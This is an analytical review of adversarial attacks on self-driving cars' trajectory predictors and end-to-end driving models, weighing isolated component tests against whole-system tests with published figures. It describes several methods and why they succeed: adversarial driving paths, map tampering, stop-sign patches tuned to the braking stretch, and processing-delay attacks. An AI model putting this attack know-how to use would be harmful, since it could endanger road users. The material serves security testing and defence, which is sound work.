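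Supporters of isolated tests can answer that researchers found the fault and largely repaired it with only the predictor, recorded tracks and a short vehicle model, without a car, a planner or a traffic simulator. Because they changed one limit at a time, they could also measure how much of the error each limit removed, which a crash in a simulator would not have shown.

A predictor can also receive a path that no car could drive, because its input is the positions estimated by the perception system, which can be wrong. *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, 2025) describes an attack that places objects near a vehicle to disturb the lidar's view of it over several frames. The vehicle's track can then jump sideways even though the vehicle drove straight. Ordinary measurement errors in successive positions can cause the same kind of jump.

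The right limits on an attack depend on who or what alters the track. If a hostile driver does, testers should limit acceleration and curvature and require that the car can still reach its future positions. Those limits are too strict for an attack on the sensors, where testers need to know how far an attacker can displace a detection and whether the tracking software would smooth out the jump.

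## Whether weaknesses found in the predictor make the whole system fail

A weakness that testers find by testing the predictor alone carries over to the whole system if it also makes the car drive dangerously. Even if a driver can follow an adversarial trajectory, the weakness may not carry over, because the self-driving car's tracking software may smooth the alteration away, the next forecast may correct the last one, or the planner may have left enough room. Supporters of isolated tests and supporters of whole-system tests expect very different rates of carry-over, and the relevant experiments are small.

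### Five steps from an altered path to a crash

Suppose an attacker drives alongside a self-driving car and weaves slightly within her lane, so that the predictor forecasts a lane change she has no intention of making. Five things have to happen before anyone gets hurt:

1. She drives the altered path, and the self-driving car's perception reports it accurately enough for the alteration to reach the predictor.
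2. The predictor forecasts wrongly.
3. The error lasts while the car makes new forecasts and new plans, several times a second.
4. The planner changes what the car does, for instance by braking hard.
5. No fallback prevents the harm, such as a driver behind who keeps enough distance to stop.

Give each step an invented probability that it happens once the earlier ones have: 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The probability of harm is then:

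$$0.8\times0.6\times0.5\times0.5\times0.3=0.036$$

An isolated test with exact positions measures only the second step, where the attack succeeds 60% of the time. Against the whole car, the attack succeeds 3.6% of the time. Even this lower rate is a concern because an attacker can try repeatedly. If her attempts are independent, 20 of them give her a 52% chance of causing harm at least once.

### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

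Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one comes from cases that have passed all the earlier steps. Engineers rarely have such figures. They are more likely to have averages from separate experiments, which do not show that some scenes are dangerous at every step.

Suppose half of the scenes are on a busy motorway, with a car close behind, and half are on a quiet street. The first two steps have the same probabilities in both places. The last three differ:

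| Scene | Error lasts | Planner reacts | No fallback prevents harm | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy motorway | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Quiet street | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.243 |

The averages in the bottom row match those in the first example, so their product is again 3.6%. But the true average rate of harm is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.243, or 11.7%. An attacker who waits until the self-driving car is on the motorway succeeds 23.3% of the time.

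She can also change what she searches for. Most attacks on predictors look for the path that causes the largest forecast error. A search for the path that causes the hardest braking might instead find one with a smaller error that lasts longer, which a test of the predictor alone would rank as the weaker attack. AdvSim, an earlier method, searches for movements of other vehicles that make the self-driving car collide or drive uncomfortably. It needs only the results of each run, not gradients.

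Searching for crashes can mislead testers, because any car can cause one by driving into another. *STRIVE*, another earlier method, sometimes produced cars that drove on the wrong side of the road. Testers can check whether the predictor caused a crash by replaying the same attack with the true future in place of the forecast. If the car still crashes, better forecasts would not have prevented it.

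### How long a wrong forecast lasts

Zhang and colleagues, whose attack raised the average forecast error by about 150%, provide some evidence on the third step. Across all their predictors and datasets, 62.2% of the attacks moved the forecast by more than 1.85 metres on average, which is half a lane. Each of those attacks had to spoil only one forecast. On Apolloscape, where a new position arrives every half second, the researchers also searched for paths that would mislead six forecasts in a row:

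| Result on Apolloscape | One forecast | Six forecasts in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in ADE | 239% | 142% |
| Increase in FDE | 206% | 127% |
| Average sideways deviation | 2.49 m | 0.95 m |
| Average deviation along the road | 6.31 m | 1.55 m |
| Deviations above 1.85 m | 53.6% | 22% |

The share of large deviations fell by more than half when the search had to use a single path for all six forecasts, instead of tailoring the path to one forecast as in the first test.

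Gibson and colleagues found that predictors depend mostly on the latest position and velocity, which suggests why this is hard. If a predictor simply extends a car's present sideways speed for three seconds, an attacker has to move sideways at 1.23 metres per second to make it forecast a shift of one lane, 3.7 metres. If she may stray at most 1 metre from her original line, she reaches the limit after 0.8 seconds and has to steer back, and the forecast swings the other way. Real predictors use more than the present speed, but an attacker faces a similar limit whenever the forecast depends mostly on the latest movement.

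The experiment gave the predictors exact positions, so it assumed that the first step succeeds. Some of the obstacles at that step are small. The attacker has to plan her path before she knows where everyone else will be, but when Zhang and colleagues made her rely on forecasts of the other road users in 75 scenes, the attack still caused errors 95% as large as with perfect knowledge. Removing half or all of the other road users also made little difference.

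Smoothing each path by averaging every position with its two neighbours before forecasting cut the error under attack by 13% but raised the error on normal paths by 28%. The attacker in this test knew about the smoothing and could allow for it. Random perception errors, which these tests did not include, might disrupt her more, since she cannot plan for them and at long range they can be larger than the alteration itself.

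### From a wrong forecast to a hard brake

How long a prediction error has to last to make the whole system fail depends on the planner. In one of Zhang and colleagues' case studies, a car drives beside the self-driving car, and the attack can move it by at most 0.5 metres. The attack raises the forecast's average deviation towards the self-driving car's lane from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. During the first three time steps, the forecast path crosses the self-driving car's path, as if the other car were changing lanes. Under the logic of Apollo's planner, the self-driving car would try to stop before the crossing point, which would take a deceleration of 12 m/s².

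The 1.27-metre deviation is well below the 1.85 metres that the researchers treat as likely to matter, so a tester who applied that threshold to the predictor alone would have counted this attack as a failure.

A defence reduced the deviation by only 28%, to 0.91 metres, but halved the deceleration to 6 m/s². A car travelling at speed $v$ that has to stop within a distance $d$ needs a deceleration of:

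$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

A car travelling at an assumed 15 metres per second must brake at 12 m/s² to stop in 9.4 metres, and at 6 m/s² to stop in 18.8 metres. A modest correction to the forecast can move the crossing point several metres farther away, and the braking required depends on that distance rather than on the displacement error.

The plan would demand braking at 12 m/s², which is more than the tyres' grip allows. The braking would not cause a collision with the attacker, who never leaves her lane. The danger is that a vehicle behind could hit the car, as a motorcycle did when a Zoox car braked.

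Engineers can make a planner less sensitive to such false alarms, but this can delay its response to real hazards. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking would probably have filtered out a fake lane change lasting less than a second, but it also removed the car's last chance to brake hard before the Tempe crash.

In one further case study, a car really is moving into the self-driving car's lane, but the attack hides the manoeuvre, so the self-driving car detects it about 2.5 seconds late. Retraining and smoothing did not help, because the altered path was already smooth. In another, a car about 10 metres ahead varies its speed slightly. The forecast path becomes up to 50% shorter, as if the car were braking, and the planner slows the self-driving car. Smoothing helped in this case.

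These cases show what can happen but not how often, because the researchers don't report how many scenes they examined to find them. They also reproduced a fake lane change in the LGSVL simulator on Baidu Apollo 6.0, a complete driving system of the kind that companies build on. Apollo's own predictor, a network that reads two seconds of past positions, forecast the lane change, and the car braked. This is a single scene, but it is the most direct evidence in their work that an attack on a predictor can change how production-type software drives a car.

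Gibson and colleagues connected their attacks to an optimisation-based planner. They report that example attacks could make a car stop suddenly from moderate speed. As in the Apollo scene, the stop causes an accident only if someone behind cannot react in time.

### Collisions across 150 scenes

In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) attacked AgentFormer and Trajectron++ on nuScenes with paths that respect a vehicle's steering and acceleration limits, and counted outcomes instead of choosing examples. The strongest attack raised AgentFormer's ADE from 1.83 to 3.39 metres, an 85% increase. When the researchers weighted errors by their effect on the plan, using Ivanovic and Pavone's method, the increase was 49%. The plan was therefore not very sensitive to some of the extra error, although this weighting misses some dangerous errors.

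Two simple planners then drove the car. One follows fixed rules and keeps to the middle of the lane. The other, based on model predictive control (MPC), compares many possible paths and may leave the lane. In one version of the test, the car made a single six-second plan and followed it to the end. In the other, it made a new plan every half second, and the attacker had to mislead a series of forecasts. The other cars followed their recorded paths.

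| Planner | New plan every 0.5 s | Collisions (of 150) | Left the road (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | No | 26 | Not applicable |
| Rule-based | Yes | 12 | Not applicable |
| MPC | No | 10 | 43 |
| MPC | Yes | 7 | 23 |

With replanning, the rule-based planner had fewer than half as many collisions, and the MPC planner left the road about half as often. The drop from 10 to 7 collisions could be due to chance. The versions with and without replanning also faced different attacks, so the table can't separate the benefit of replanning from the difficulty of misleading several forecasts with one path.

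Cao and colleagues give no figures for the same drives without an attack, which makes the attack's effect hard to judge. Some collisions could have happened without it, since in tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, one planner caused 6 collisions in 50 difficult scenes even with perfect forecasts. The attack succeeded in 8% of scenes if it caused all 12 of the rule-based planner's collisions, and in fewer if some would have happened anyway.

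The MPC planner looks safer if a tester counts only collisions. If departures from the road also count as failures, between 23 and 30 of its 150 drives failed, depending on how many had both a collision and a departure. That is 15% to 20%, again before subtracting the failures that would have happened without an attack.

The danger could be higher than either figure, because the attack aimed to cause large forecast errors, not crashes. But replaying recorded traffic can also make the danger look greater than it is. In one reported example, the self-driving car stops because of a wrong forecast and a replayed car hits it from behind, a collision that a real driver might have avoided.

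Cao and colleagues also trained AgentFormer on attacked paths. Its ADE under attack fell from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, but the share of forecasts that missed the true path in ordinary traffic rose from 28.2% to 35.1%. They evaluated this defence only on its forecasts, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented any of the collisions.

### Changing the map instead of the path

An attacker who drives an adversarial trajectory has to be close to the target car, which may do something unexpected. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues consider an attacker who instead breaks into the server from which cars download their maps. The attacker slightly changes the map around a road user, which makes the predictor misjudge where that road user will go.

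The researchers attacked the map inputs of four predictors on nuScenes. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer read the map as an image, and the attack altered its pixels, for example by changing their brightness very slightly or switching up to 50 of them between "road" and "not road". LaPred and PGP read the map as points along the lanes, and the attack shifted those points. Forecast errors rose by 29% to 110%. Two defences they tested worked against the attacks.

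Gibson and colleagues also found that an undetectable change to the map image could greatly increase the error of Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. This complicates the advice to rely more on maps, since an attacker could alter the map too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, giving Trajectron++ a map did cut its ADE under path attacks by 31%, because the altered positions then had less influence on its predictions.

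With an altered map, nobody has to drive an altered path, and the change stays in place from one forecast to the next, so the first and third steps of carry-over look easier for the attacker. But Zheng and colleagues computed each change for one road user at one moment. The predictors that read images cut out a piece of map around the road user and rotate it to match the road user's heading. Once the road user has moved a few metres, the same altered pixels appear somewhere else in the input and may no longer have the intended effect.

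The fourth step also changes, because many planners use the same map as the predictor. If an attacker shifts the points that mark a lane, the planner may steer the self-driving car along the shifted lane even if every forecast is right. Or the car may detect that the map no longer matches its camera images. Scoring the forecasts alone captures neither effect. The published error increases show a weakness in the predictors, but not whether the car would drive any worse.

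### Stop signs that detectors missed and cars obeyed

Researchers have measured the effect of component weaknesses on the whole system more thoroughly for perception than for prediction. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested attacks that use a printed pattern stuck on a stop sign to make the car's detector miss it. Earlier researchers had scored such attacks by how often the detector missed the sign in single camera frames.

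Wang and colleagues printed the patterns at full size and filmed the signs from a real roadside at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors missed each sign at each distance, then simulated a car that missed the signs at those rates. The car used a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and common steering and speed controllers. They ran the simulation ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

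The most successful attack made its detector miss the sign in 71.2% of cases, averaged over all distances, but none of the original attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign.

The tracker explains most of this result. It keeps a sign that the detector has found and deletes it only after several misses in a row, six in Apollo's setting. The attacks worked best when the car was far away, and by the time it came near the point where it had to start braking, the detector usually detected the sign again.

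The 71.2% also exaggerates the attack's effect. The detector, YOLO v2, could not detect even an unaltered stop sign from more than 20 metres away. Averaging the researchers' figures for the unaltered sign in the same way gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the pattern added less than five percentage points.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the car. They worked out the stretch of road that matters, which runs from the distance at which the detector first sees a sign to the last point at which the car can still stop. They tuned the patterns to that stretch and matched the training images to the sizes at which a moving car's camera sees the sign:

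| Attack and detector | Version | Missed, all distances | Missed, critical stretch | Signs run at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% | – | – |
| | Redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | Original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| | Redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | Original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
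| | Redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

Dashes mark speeds the researchers excluded because the car did not reliably stop even for an unaltered sign. The 10% in the last row required an extra adjustment to the pattern.

Under both the original attack on YOLO v2 and the redesigned attack on YOLO v3, the detector missed the stop sign about 70% of the time. At 25 mph, however, the car using YOLO v2 always stopped, while the car using YOLO v3 ran the sign in 40% of drives. The overall miss rate, which earlier researchers had reported, was not enough to tell which attack was dangerous.

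The tracker turns a moderate change in the miss rate into a large change in driving. If each frame is missed independently with probability $q$, the chance of missing six particular frames in a row is $q^6$. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the original attack on YOLO v3 had a miss rate of 12.7%, which makes the chance of six misses in a row about 4 in a million. The redesigned attack had a miss rate of 94%, which raises that chance to 69%. In practice, though, misses probably cluster, because successive frames look alike. The simulation dropped frames at random within each distance range, so it may have made the original attacks look somewhat weaker than they are.

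Whether the attack made the whole system fail also depended on how hard the car braked. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. One that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36 metres, and the detector misses more signs at that distance. With the harder braking, the original attack on YOLO v5 never made the car run the sign under any of three tracker settings. With the gentler braking, the same attack on the same detector made the car run it in 20% of drives under one setting and 50% under another.

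The zero result does not hold for every kind of object either. An older attack, a T-shirt with a pattern that hides the wearer from detectors, led to collisions with the simulated pedestrian in 47% of drives on average. Redesigning it raised the figure to 82%.

Supporters of whole-system tests are right that years of research reported high success rates for attacks that never made this car run a stop sign. But the detectors' weakness was real, as supporters of isolated tests can reply, because it became dangerous once someone designed the attack properly. This second point matters more for engineers who have to defend a car against people who will keep trying to attack it.

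A tracker with a memory sits between the detector and the driving decision, but in many driving stacks nothing similar sits between the forecast and the planner. A single bad forecast may therefore affect the plan at once, as in the fake lane change. The redesign also suggests that attacks on predictors could become more effective, since most of them still aim for large average errors. Testers can use the same idea without running a whole car, by evaluating the forecast at the moments when the planner has to commit. Schumann and colleagues did something close to this by forecasting left turns at the last moment when the self-driving car could still stop.

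### What system-level tests cover

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues searched three databases for research published from January 2017 to January 2024 to see how many attacks had led to failures of a whole vehicle (*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). The search returned 9,748 papers. They filtered these by venue, title and abstract, followed references, read the remaining 50 in full and kept 21.

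Thirteen of the 21 attacked perception, seven attacked end-to-end models, and only one attacked a component that the researchers class as prediction and planning. That one planted a hidden trigger in a controller that manages a car's speed in traffic jams, and did not involve a trajectory predictor.

A taxonomy like this can't show how often weaknesses carry over to the whole system, because the researchers included only papers that reported a system-level failure, so all 21 attacks succeeded. The small number of papers on prediction may also reflect where security researchers publish and which venues passed the filter. Zhang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both reported attacks that affected driving, and their papers fall within the search dates, but neither attack is among the 21.

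One of the 21 attacks comes close to an attack on a predictor. Malware altered the positions that the detection, tracking and sensor-fusion software passed on, so that a car in another lane seemed to be moving into the self-driving car's lane, and the self-driving car made an emergency braking manoeuvre. The effect resembles the fake lane change, but the attacker altered the track in the self-driving car's software and did not have to drive a car along it. Testers would need different limits for this kind of attack than for a hostile driver, and the first of the five steps would become almost certain once the malware was running.

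Most of the 21 papers ran their attacks in simulators. Tests on hardware are more realistic in some respects, but the vehicle may have little in common with a car. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, attacked small wheeled robots that drove at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network steered each robot using images of the road from one camera. There were no other road users to forecast and no predictor, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on whether forecasting errors carry over to the rest of a system. It did measure how an attack affects the speed of the software, which tests of a single model usually leave out.

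### Failures that a test of the predictor would miss

Tran and colleagues found that a slow predictor can make the car drive worse. Testers can time the predictor on its own, but delays may also arise elsewhere in the car.

SlowTrack, one of the attacks in the taxonomy, causes such a delay by making the car's camera software detect many objects that don't exist. The software takes longer to process each frame because it has to track them all. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that the attack caused crashes with a success rate of 95%. A tester who gave the predictor ordinary tracks would see nothing wrong. Even a tester who added hundreds of invented road users and timed the forecasts would measure only the predictor's share of the delay, since the tracker slows down too.

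The attacks tested by Nguyen and colleagues also slowed the robots' image processing. One attack, which searched in ten steps for the most misleading change to the camera image, disturbed the steering and cut the number of frames processed per second by 68.5%. Much of this loss occurred because the attack ran on the robot's own processor. An attacker who prepared the images elsewhere would not slow the robot in this way. Attacks that only delayed or dropped frames cut the frame rate by about 75% but hardly changed the steering at the low speeds tested.

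The consequences of a processing delay grow with the car's speed. Suppose a car processes ten frames per second and an attack cuts the rate by 68.5%, to about three. The time between frames rises from 0.1 to 0.32 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the car may travel an extra 3.3 metres before it can react to something new, and any backlog of unprocessed frames would add to that distance. Every forecast it makes in the meantime could still be accurate for the positions it received.

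Some failures arise only because the parts share an input or respond to one another. For example, an altered map can mislead both the predictor and the planner. An attacker can also watch the self-driving car brake and then adjust her own driving to keep it braking, an interaction that recorded driving data cannot contain.

Once engineers know about these failures, they can reproduce some of them in isolated tests by timing the predictor on crowded scenes, delaying its inputs or replaying tracks of nonexistent objects. But they can't identify these conditions from the predictor alone, because the causes lie in the tracker, the planner, the shared processor or the attacker's view of the car.

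## Whether the predictor can be tested alone in end-to-end models

The isolated tests described so far depend on a tester being able to correct or alter the list of positions that perception passes to the predictor. The jointly trained parts of an end-to-end model usually pass each other learned numbers with no stated meaning, and some of these models have no forecasting part.

"End-to-end" once meant a single network that turned a camera image into a steering angle. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of work up to June 2026, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also count models with recognisable parts for detection or forecasting, as long as training ties the model's parts to the final driving task.

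### How UniAD's forecasts reach its plan

The best-known model with a forecasting part inside is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. It works in six steps:

1. An image network turns the camera images into a top-down grid of the surroundings, with 256 learned numbers per cell.
2. The tracking part searches the grid and keeps a "query", a list of 256 numbers, for each road user it finds. One more query represents the self-driving car.
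3. The mapping part produces similar queries for lanes, dividers and crossings.
4. The forecasting part combines all these queries and gives six possible futures for each road user over the next six seconds. It also updates the self-driving car's query.
5. The occupancy part predicts which areas of the road will be occupied over the next two seconds.
6. The planner combines the self-driving car's query with a command such as "turn left", reads the grid, and produces a three-second path.

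The forecast positions, which testers score by minADE, don't go to the planner. The forecasting part influences the plan by updating the self-driving car's query and by passing its internal features to the occupancy part. Before the car uses the planned path $\hat{\tau}$, UniAD replaces it with the path $\tau$ that minimises this cost:

$$f(\tau)=\lVert\tau-\hat{\tau}\rVert_2+5\sum_t D(\tau_t,\hat{O}^t)$$

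$D$ grows as the self-driving car's position at step $t$ gets closer to cells that the occupancy forecast $\hat{O}^t$ marks as occupied. A wrong forecast for another car far from the planned path has no effect on $D$. Two thirds of the positions that minADE scores are also more than two seconds ahead, which the occupancy forecast doesn't cover.

Hu and colleagues trained versions of UniAD with different parts and compared their plans on nuScenes recordings:

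| Parts in the model | minADE of forecasts (m) | Plan's distance from the human's path (m) | Collision rate of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner only | – | 1.131 | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping, forecasting, planner | 0.741 | 1.014 | 0.717% |
| All of these and occupancy | 0.728 | 1.004 | 0.430% |

Adding the occupancy part cut the collision rate by 40% but improved the forecasts by less than 2%, so a tester who looked only at minADE would have seen almost no difference. The developers' page for version 2.0, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving (UniAD)*, gives a minADE of 0.79 metres and a collision rate of 0.29%, compared with 0.71 metres and 0.31% in the original paper. If the test settings match, the forecasts became 11% worse while the plans stayed about as safe.

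All these figures come from open-loop tests. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in closed loop.

### Forecasting in newer designs

Some newer models still have a forecasting part that testers can score. *UniLION* (2025) describes a single model for detection, tracking, mapping, occupancy, forecasting and planning, and reports its forecasts for vehicles and pedestrians separately from its plans. VAD, from the same period as UniAD, has parts for detection, road layout, forecasting and planning but not occupancy, according to *VLP* (2024). *VLP* added training signals from a language model to both VAD and UniAD.

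*QuAD* (2024) presents a planner that queries whether particular places will be free at particular times, instead of relying on a forecast path for each object. A tester could score the answers to those queries, which would focus the test on places that matter to the plan. The tester could not use displacement error, because the answers are not paths.

World models predict how a scene will develop, and some represent that prediction only as learned features. A tester could train a small extra network to read other cars' positions from these features. If it succeeds, the information is present in the model, but the planner may not use it.

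A similar problem arises with vision-language-action models, driving models built on networks that learn from images and text together. These models may describe a scene in words and also produce a path or driving commands. A tester could ask such a model whether an oncoming car is about to turn and score the answer, but a correct answer wouldn't show that the model used that prediction to choose its path. Guan and colleagues list the link between language and action as an open problem. They also note that earlier surveys contain little on whether language improves closed-loop driving, rather than only answers and explanations.

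The most extreme end-to-end networks go straight from camera images to controls. They produce no forecast to score, so testers can only measure the controls they output. The attack in *UniAda* (2026), for example, searches for one barely visible change to the images that causes errors in both speed and steering throughout a drive.

### Which input to hold fixed

For a model like UniAD, a tester who wants to compare forecasting parts on identical inputs has three choices:

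| Input held fixed | What the forecast score measures | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Perception and forecasting together | A better image network also improves the score |
| Top-down grid | Tracking, mapping and forecasting together | Testers must record it again after retraining the image network |
| Queries for road users and lanes | Forecasting alone | Queries have no known correct values, and retraining changes them |

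*Visual Point Cloud Forecasting enables Scalable Autonomous Driving* (2023) pre-trained UniAD, an image-based model, in a different way, and tracking, mapping, forecasting, occupancy and planning all improved. The better forecasts don't show that the forecasting part itself improved, since it also received better inputs.

Holding the queries fixed comes closest to testing an ordinary predictor alone. But a tester can't correct a query the way an annotator corrects a track, because nobody knows which 256 numbers would describe a car perfectly. Even a perfect query might not suit UniAD's forecasting part, which was trained with an imperfect tracker. During training, Hu and colleagues adjusted each true future path so that a vehicle could realistically follow it from the car's tracked position. This lowered minADE from 0.747 to 0.710 metres.

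Supporters of whole-system tests conclude that joint training removes the boundary needed to test the predictor alone. In their survey of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues regard joint training as a way to share information and resolve incompatibilities between parts, so a predictor that works well with its own tracker may be working as its developers intended. Testing it with another tracker's output would penalise it for that.

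The boundary doesn't always disappear completely, though. To save memory, Hu and colleagues froze UniAD's image network and the encoder that produces the grid before training the forecasting and planning parts, so training for planning never changed the grid. Engineers could compare several designs for the later parts on the same recorded grids, and any difference in the results would come from those parts.

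A tester could also copy queries between scenes instead of inventing correct ones. Suppose a simulator produces two versions of the left-turn scene, one in which the oncoming driver turns and one in which she waits. The tester runs the model on the waiting version but replaces the driver's query with the one from the turning version. If the forecast changes to a turn and the planned path stays the same, the plan doesn't depend on that forecast. A weakness of this method is that the planner also reads the grid, which would still show a waiting car.

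### Forecasts for cars the model didn't detect

As in any test on perceived inputs, testers have to match each forecast to a real road user. For UniAD, Hu and colleagues match a detected vehicle to a real one if their positions are within 1 metre, and compute minADE only for these matches. The metric therefore excludes a car that the model placed 1.1 metres from its true position, as well as any car that the model missed.

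This can make a better model look worse. Suppose ten cars are near the self-driving car. Model X detects the six nearest, with an average forecast error of 0.8 metres. Model Y forecasts those six equally well and also detects the other four, for which its average error is 2.3 metres. The minADE is 0.8 metres for X and 1.4 metres for Y.

Something like this may have happened with the three sizes of UniAD:

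| Version | Tracking accuracy (AMOTA) | minADE (m) | End-to-end prediction accuracy (EPA) | Collision rate of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.241 | 0.788 | 0.381 | 0.32% |
| Base | 0.359 | 0.708 | 0.456 | 0.31% |
| Large | 0.409 | 0.723 | 0.508 | 0.29% |

EPA also accounts for missed and invented objects. The base version has the best minADE, but the large version has the best tracking and EPA. The large version probably detects more of the vehicles that are hard to forecast, though Hu and colleagues don't test this explanation. To check it, a tester could compare the two versions only on vehicles that both detected, and report the rest separately.

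Hu and colleagues also use minFDE-AP, which works like the average precision of Xu and colleagues but with stricter limits of 1 metre for the detection and 2 metres for the end of the forecast. A model can't raise this score by ignoring difficult cars, but the score doesn't separate forecasting from detection. A tester who reports both kinds of score can at least see which one changed.

Matching also affects training. UniAD's tracking part pairs each query with a real road user, and the forecasting part uses the same pairs to decide which future path is correct. If a pair is wrong, the forecasting part is trained on the wrong road user's path. Forecast errors can therefore come from the tracking part even when a tester supplies the queries directly.

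### Adding noise inside the model

Researchers can still look for weak points by adding noise where one part passes its output to the next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, did this with UniAD on nuScenes. They added noise to the images, to the features of road users and of the map, and to the features that the forecasting part produces for road users and for the self-driving car. A search then adjusted all the noise together over ten rounds to make every part's output worse. For comparison, they also ran two attacks that changed only the images:

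| Attack | Tracker's recall | minADE (m) | Plan's distance from the human's path (m) | Collision rate of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 0.733 | 1.09 | 0.32% |
| One pattern for all images | 9.5% | 1.119 | 1.31 | 0.45% |
| Pattern tailored to each image | 5.1% | 1.424 | 2.90 | 2.27% |
| Noise inside the model as well | 5.1% | 2.985 | 5.37 | 4.33% |

Recall is the share of road users that the tracker finds. The tracker found only 5.1% of them, so the minADE in the last two rows covers only those few. The system no longer produced forecasts for the rest.

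The single pattern for all images cut recall by almost four fifths, but the plan moved only 0.22 metres farther from the human's path. This may be because the planner uses the grid as well as the queries. Hu and colleagues show two frames of a scene in which the tracker missed one car in both frames and another in just one, yet the planner gave strong weight to the areas where the cars were. These weights don't prove that the planner would have avoided the cars. A simpler explanation is that a plan to keep driving often stays close to the human's path in a recording, whether or not the model has detected other road users.

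The attack inside the model did the most damage, but it also had more places to add noise, so the comparison doesn't show that the connections between parts are more vulnerable than the camera input. The noise affected every connection at once, so the result also doesn't show which part caused the bad plans.

*RobustE2E* (2024), a benchmark that some of the same researchers helped develop, adds noise at one point at a time. For each point, the researchers searched for noise that would worsen a nearby task and, separately, for noise that would worsen the plan. Noise aimed at nearby tasks raised the forecast error (minADE) by 2.32 metres on average. Noise aimed at the plan raised it by only 0.19 metres but did more damage to the plan. Ranking the two kinds of noise by forecast error would therefore have put the less dangerous kind first.

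Noise added to the images hurt the forecasts more than noise added between the tracking and forecasting parts, but noise between those parts hurt the plan more. Noise between the forecasting and occupancy parts made the occupancy forecast worse but did not change the plan much, and it affected the collision rate slightly more. This fits UniAD's design, which uses the occupancy forecast only to push the finished path away from obstacles.

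The researchers conclude that the planner has limited ability to recover from failures in earlier parts. Testing parts in isolation would not have revealed which failures mattered, since every one of these results required running the planner. But a test that only changed the images and scored the plan would not have located the sensitive connection. The experiment combines the two approaches by running the whole model while changing one part of it.

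The study's main weakness is how it set the size of the noise. The researchers had no guideline for how much to disturb internal features, so they used the same limit, 0.2, at every connection. If the numbers at one connection typically range from −1 to 1 and those at another from −10 to 10, a shift of 0.2 is 10% of the first range but only 1% of the second. The first connection may then look more fragile merely because its numbers are smaller. Testers could instead measure how much ordinary fog or glare changes the numbers at each connection and set the limits accordingly.

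*RobustE2E* also compares UniAD with ST-P3, a simpler model with one task each for perception, prediction and planning. On average, attacks increased the planning error by 59% for UniAD and 83% for ST-P3. The researchers attribute the difference to UniAD's additional tasks, but this comparison can't establish that because the models differ in many other ways. Running the same attacks on UniAD with and without its occupancy part would be a better test.

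### Training one part against attacks

If a test locates a weak part, engineers can train that part on disturbed inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, from the University of Waterloo, follows this approach with a lane-keeping agent. It attacks the agent's steering and lane-detection parts separately and measures, in closed loop, how often and how soon the agent fails. Attacks on steering quickly caused failures, while attacks on lane detection needed much larger disturbances to have a comparable effect. Random noise of the same size as the steering attacks hardly changed the steering.

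The defence therefore targeted the steering part alone. This part computes the car's own steering angle and doesn't forecast other road users, so the result isn't evidence of how fragile predictors are. The result does show that testers can disturb one part at a time while the car is driving.

In a jointly trained model, it is harder to retrain one part without affecting the others. If engineers retrain UniAD's tracking part on noisy images, its queries will change, and the forecasting part, which learned from the old queries, may get worse even if tracking improves. They could freeze everything else and require the new queries to stay close to the old ones, or retrain all the parts together. Retraining everything also requires balancing the tasks, because tracking and planning errors have different units. If the tracking error dominates the total, training may favor tracking over planning.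 Either way, they would need to check the plan as well as the part they set out to improve.

### What closed-loop benchmarks reveal about causes

Guan and colleagues describe a shift towards benchmarks that test how well an end-to-end model drives, such as Bench2Drive and NAVSIM. An older closed-loop benchmark, NoCrash, showed that once a model trained to copy human drivers strays from what a human would do, it meets situations that are rare in its training data and makes further mistakes.

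These benchmarks show that a model fails and often how. *RobustE2E* tested ST-P3 in closed loop on routes in the CARLA simulator, with and without noise in its camera images. With the noise, its average driving score over six experiments fell from 88.2 to 29.5. The detailed scores showed that the car left its lane, collided and failed to reach its destination, but not whether ST-P3 had missed another car, forecast that car's path wrongly or planned badly despite a good forecast.

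The researchers conclude that driving systems amplify a model's lack of robustness, but their experiment doesn't measure amplification because it compares a driving score with errors in metres and the attacks also differed. *AD2*, by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, also tests end-to-end agents in CARLA, using electromagnetic interference, ghost objects added to the images, and camera blur caused by sound waves. These tests cover realistic ways for an attack to enter the car, and they also treat the model as a whole.

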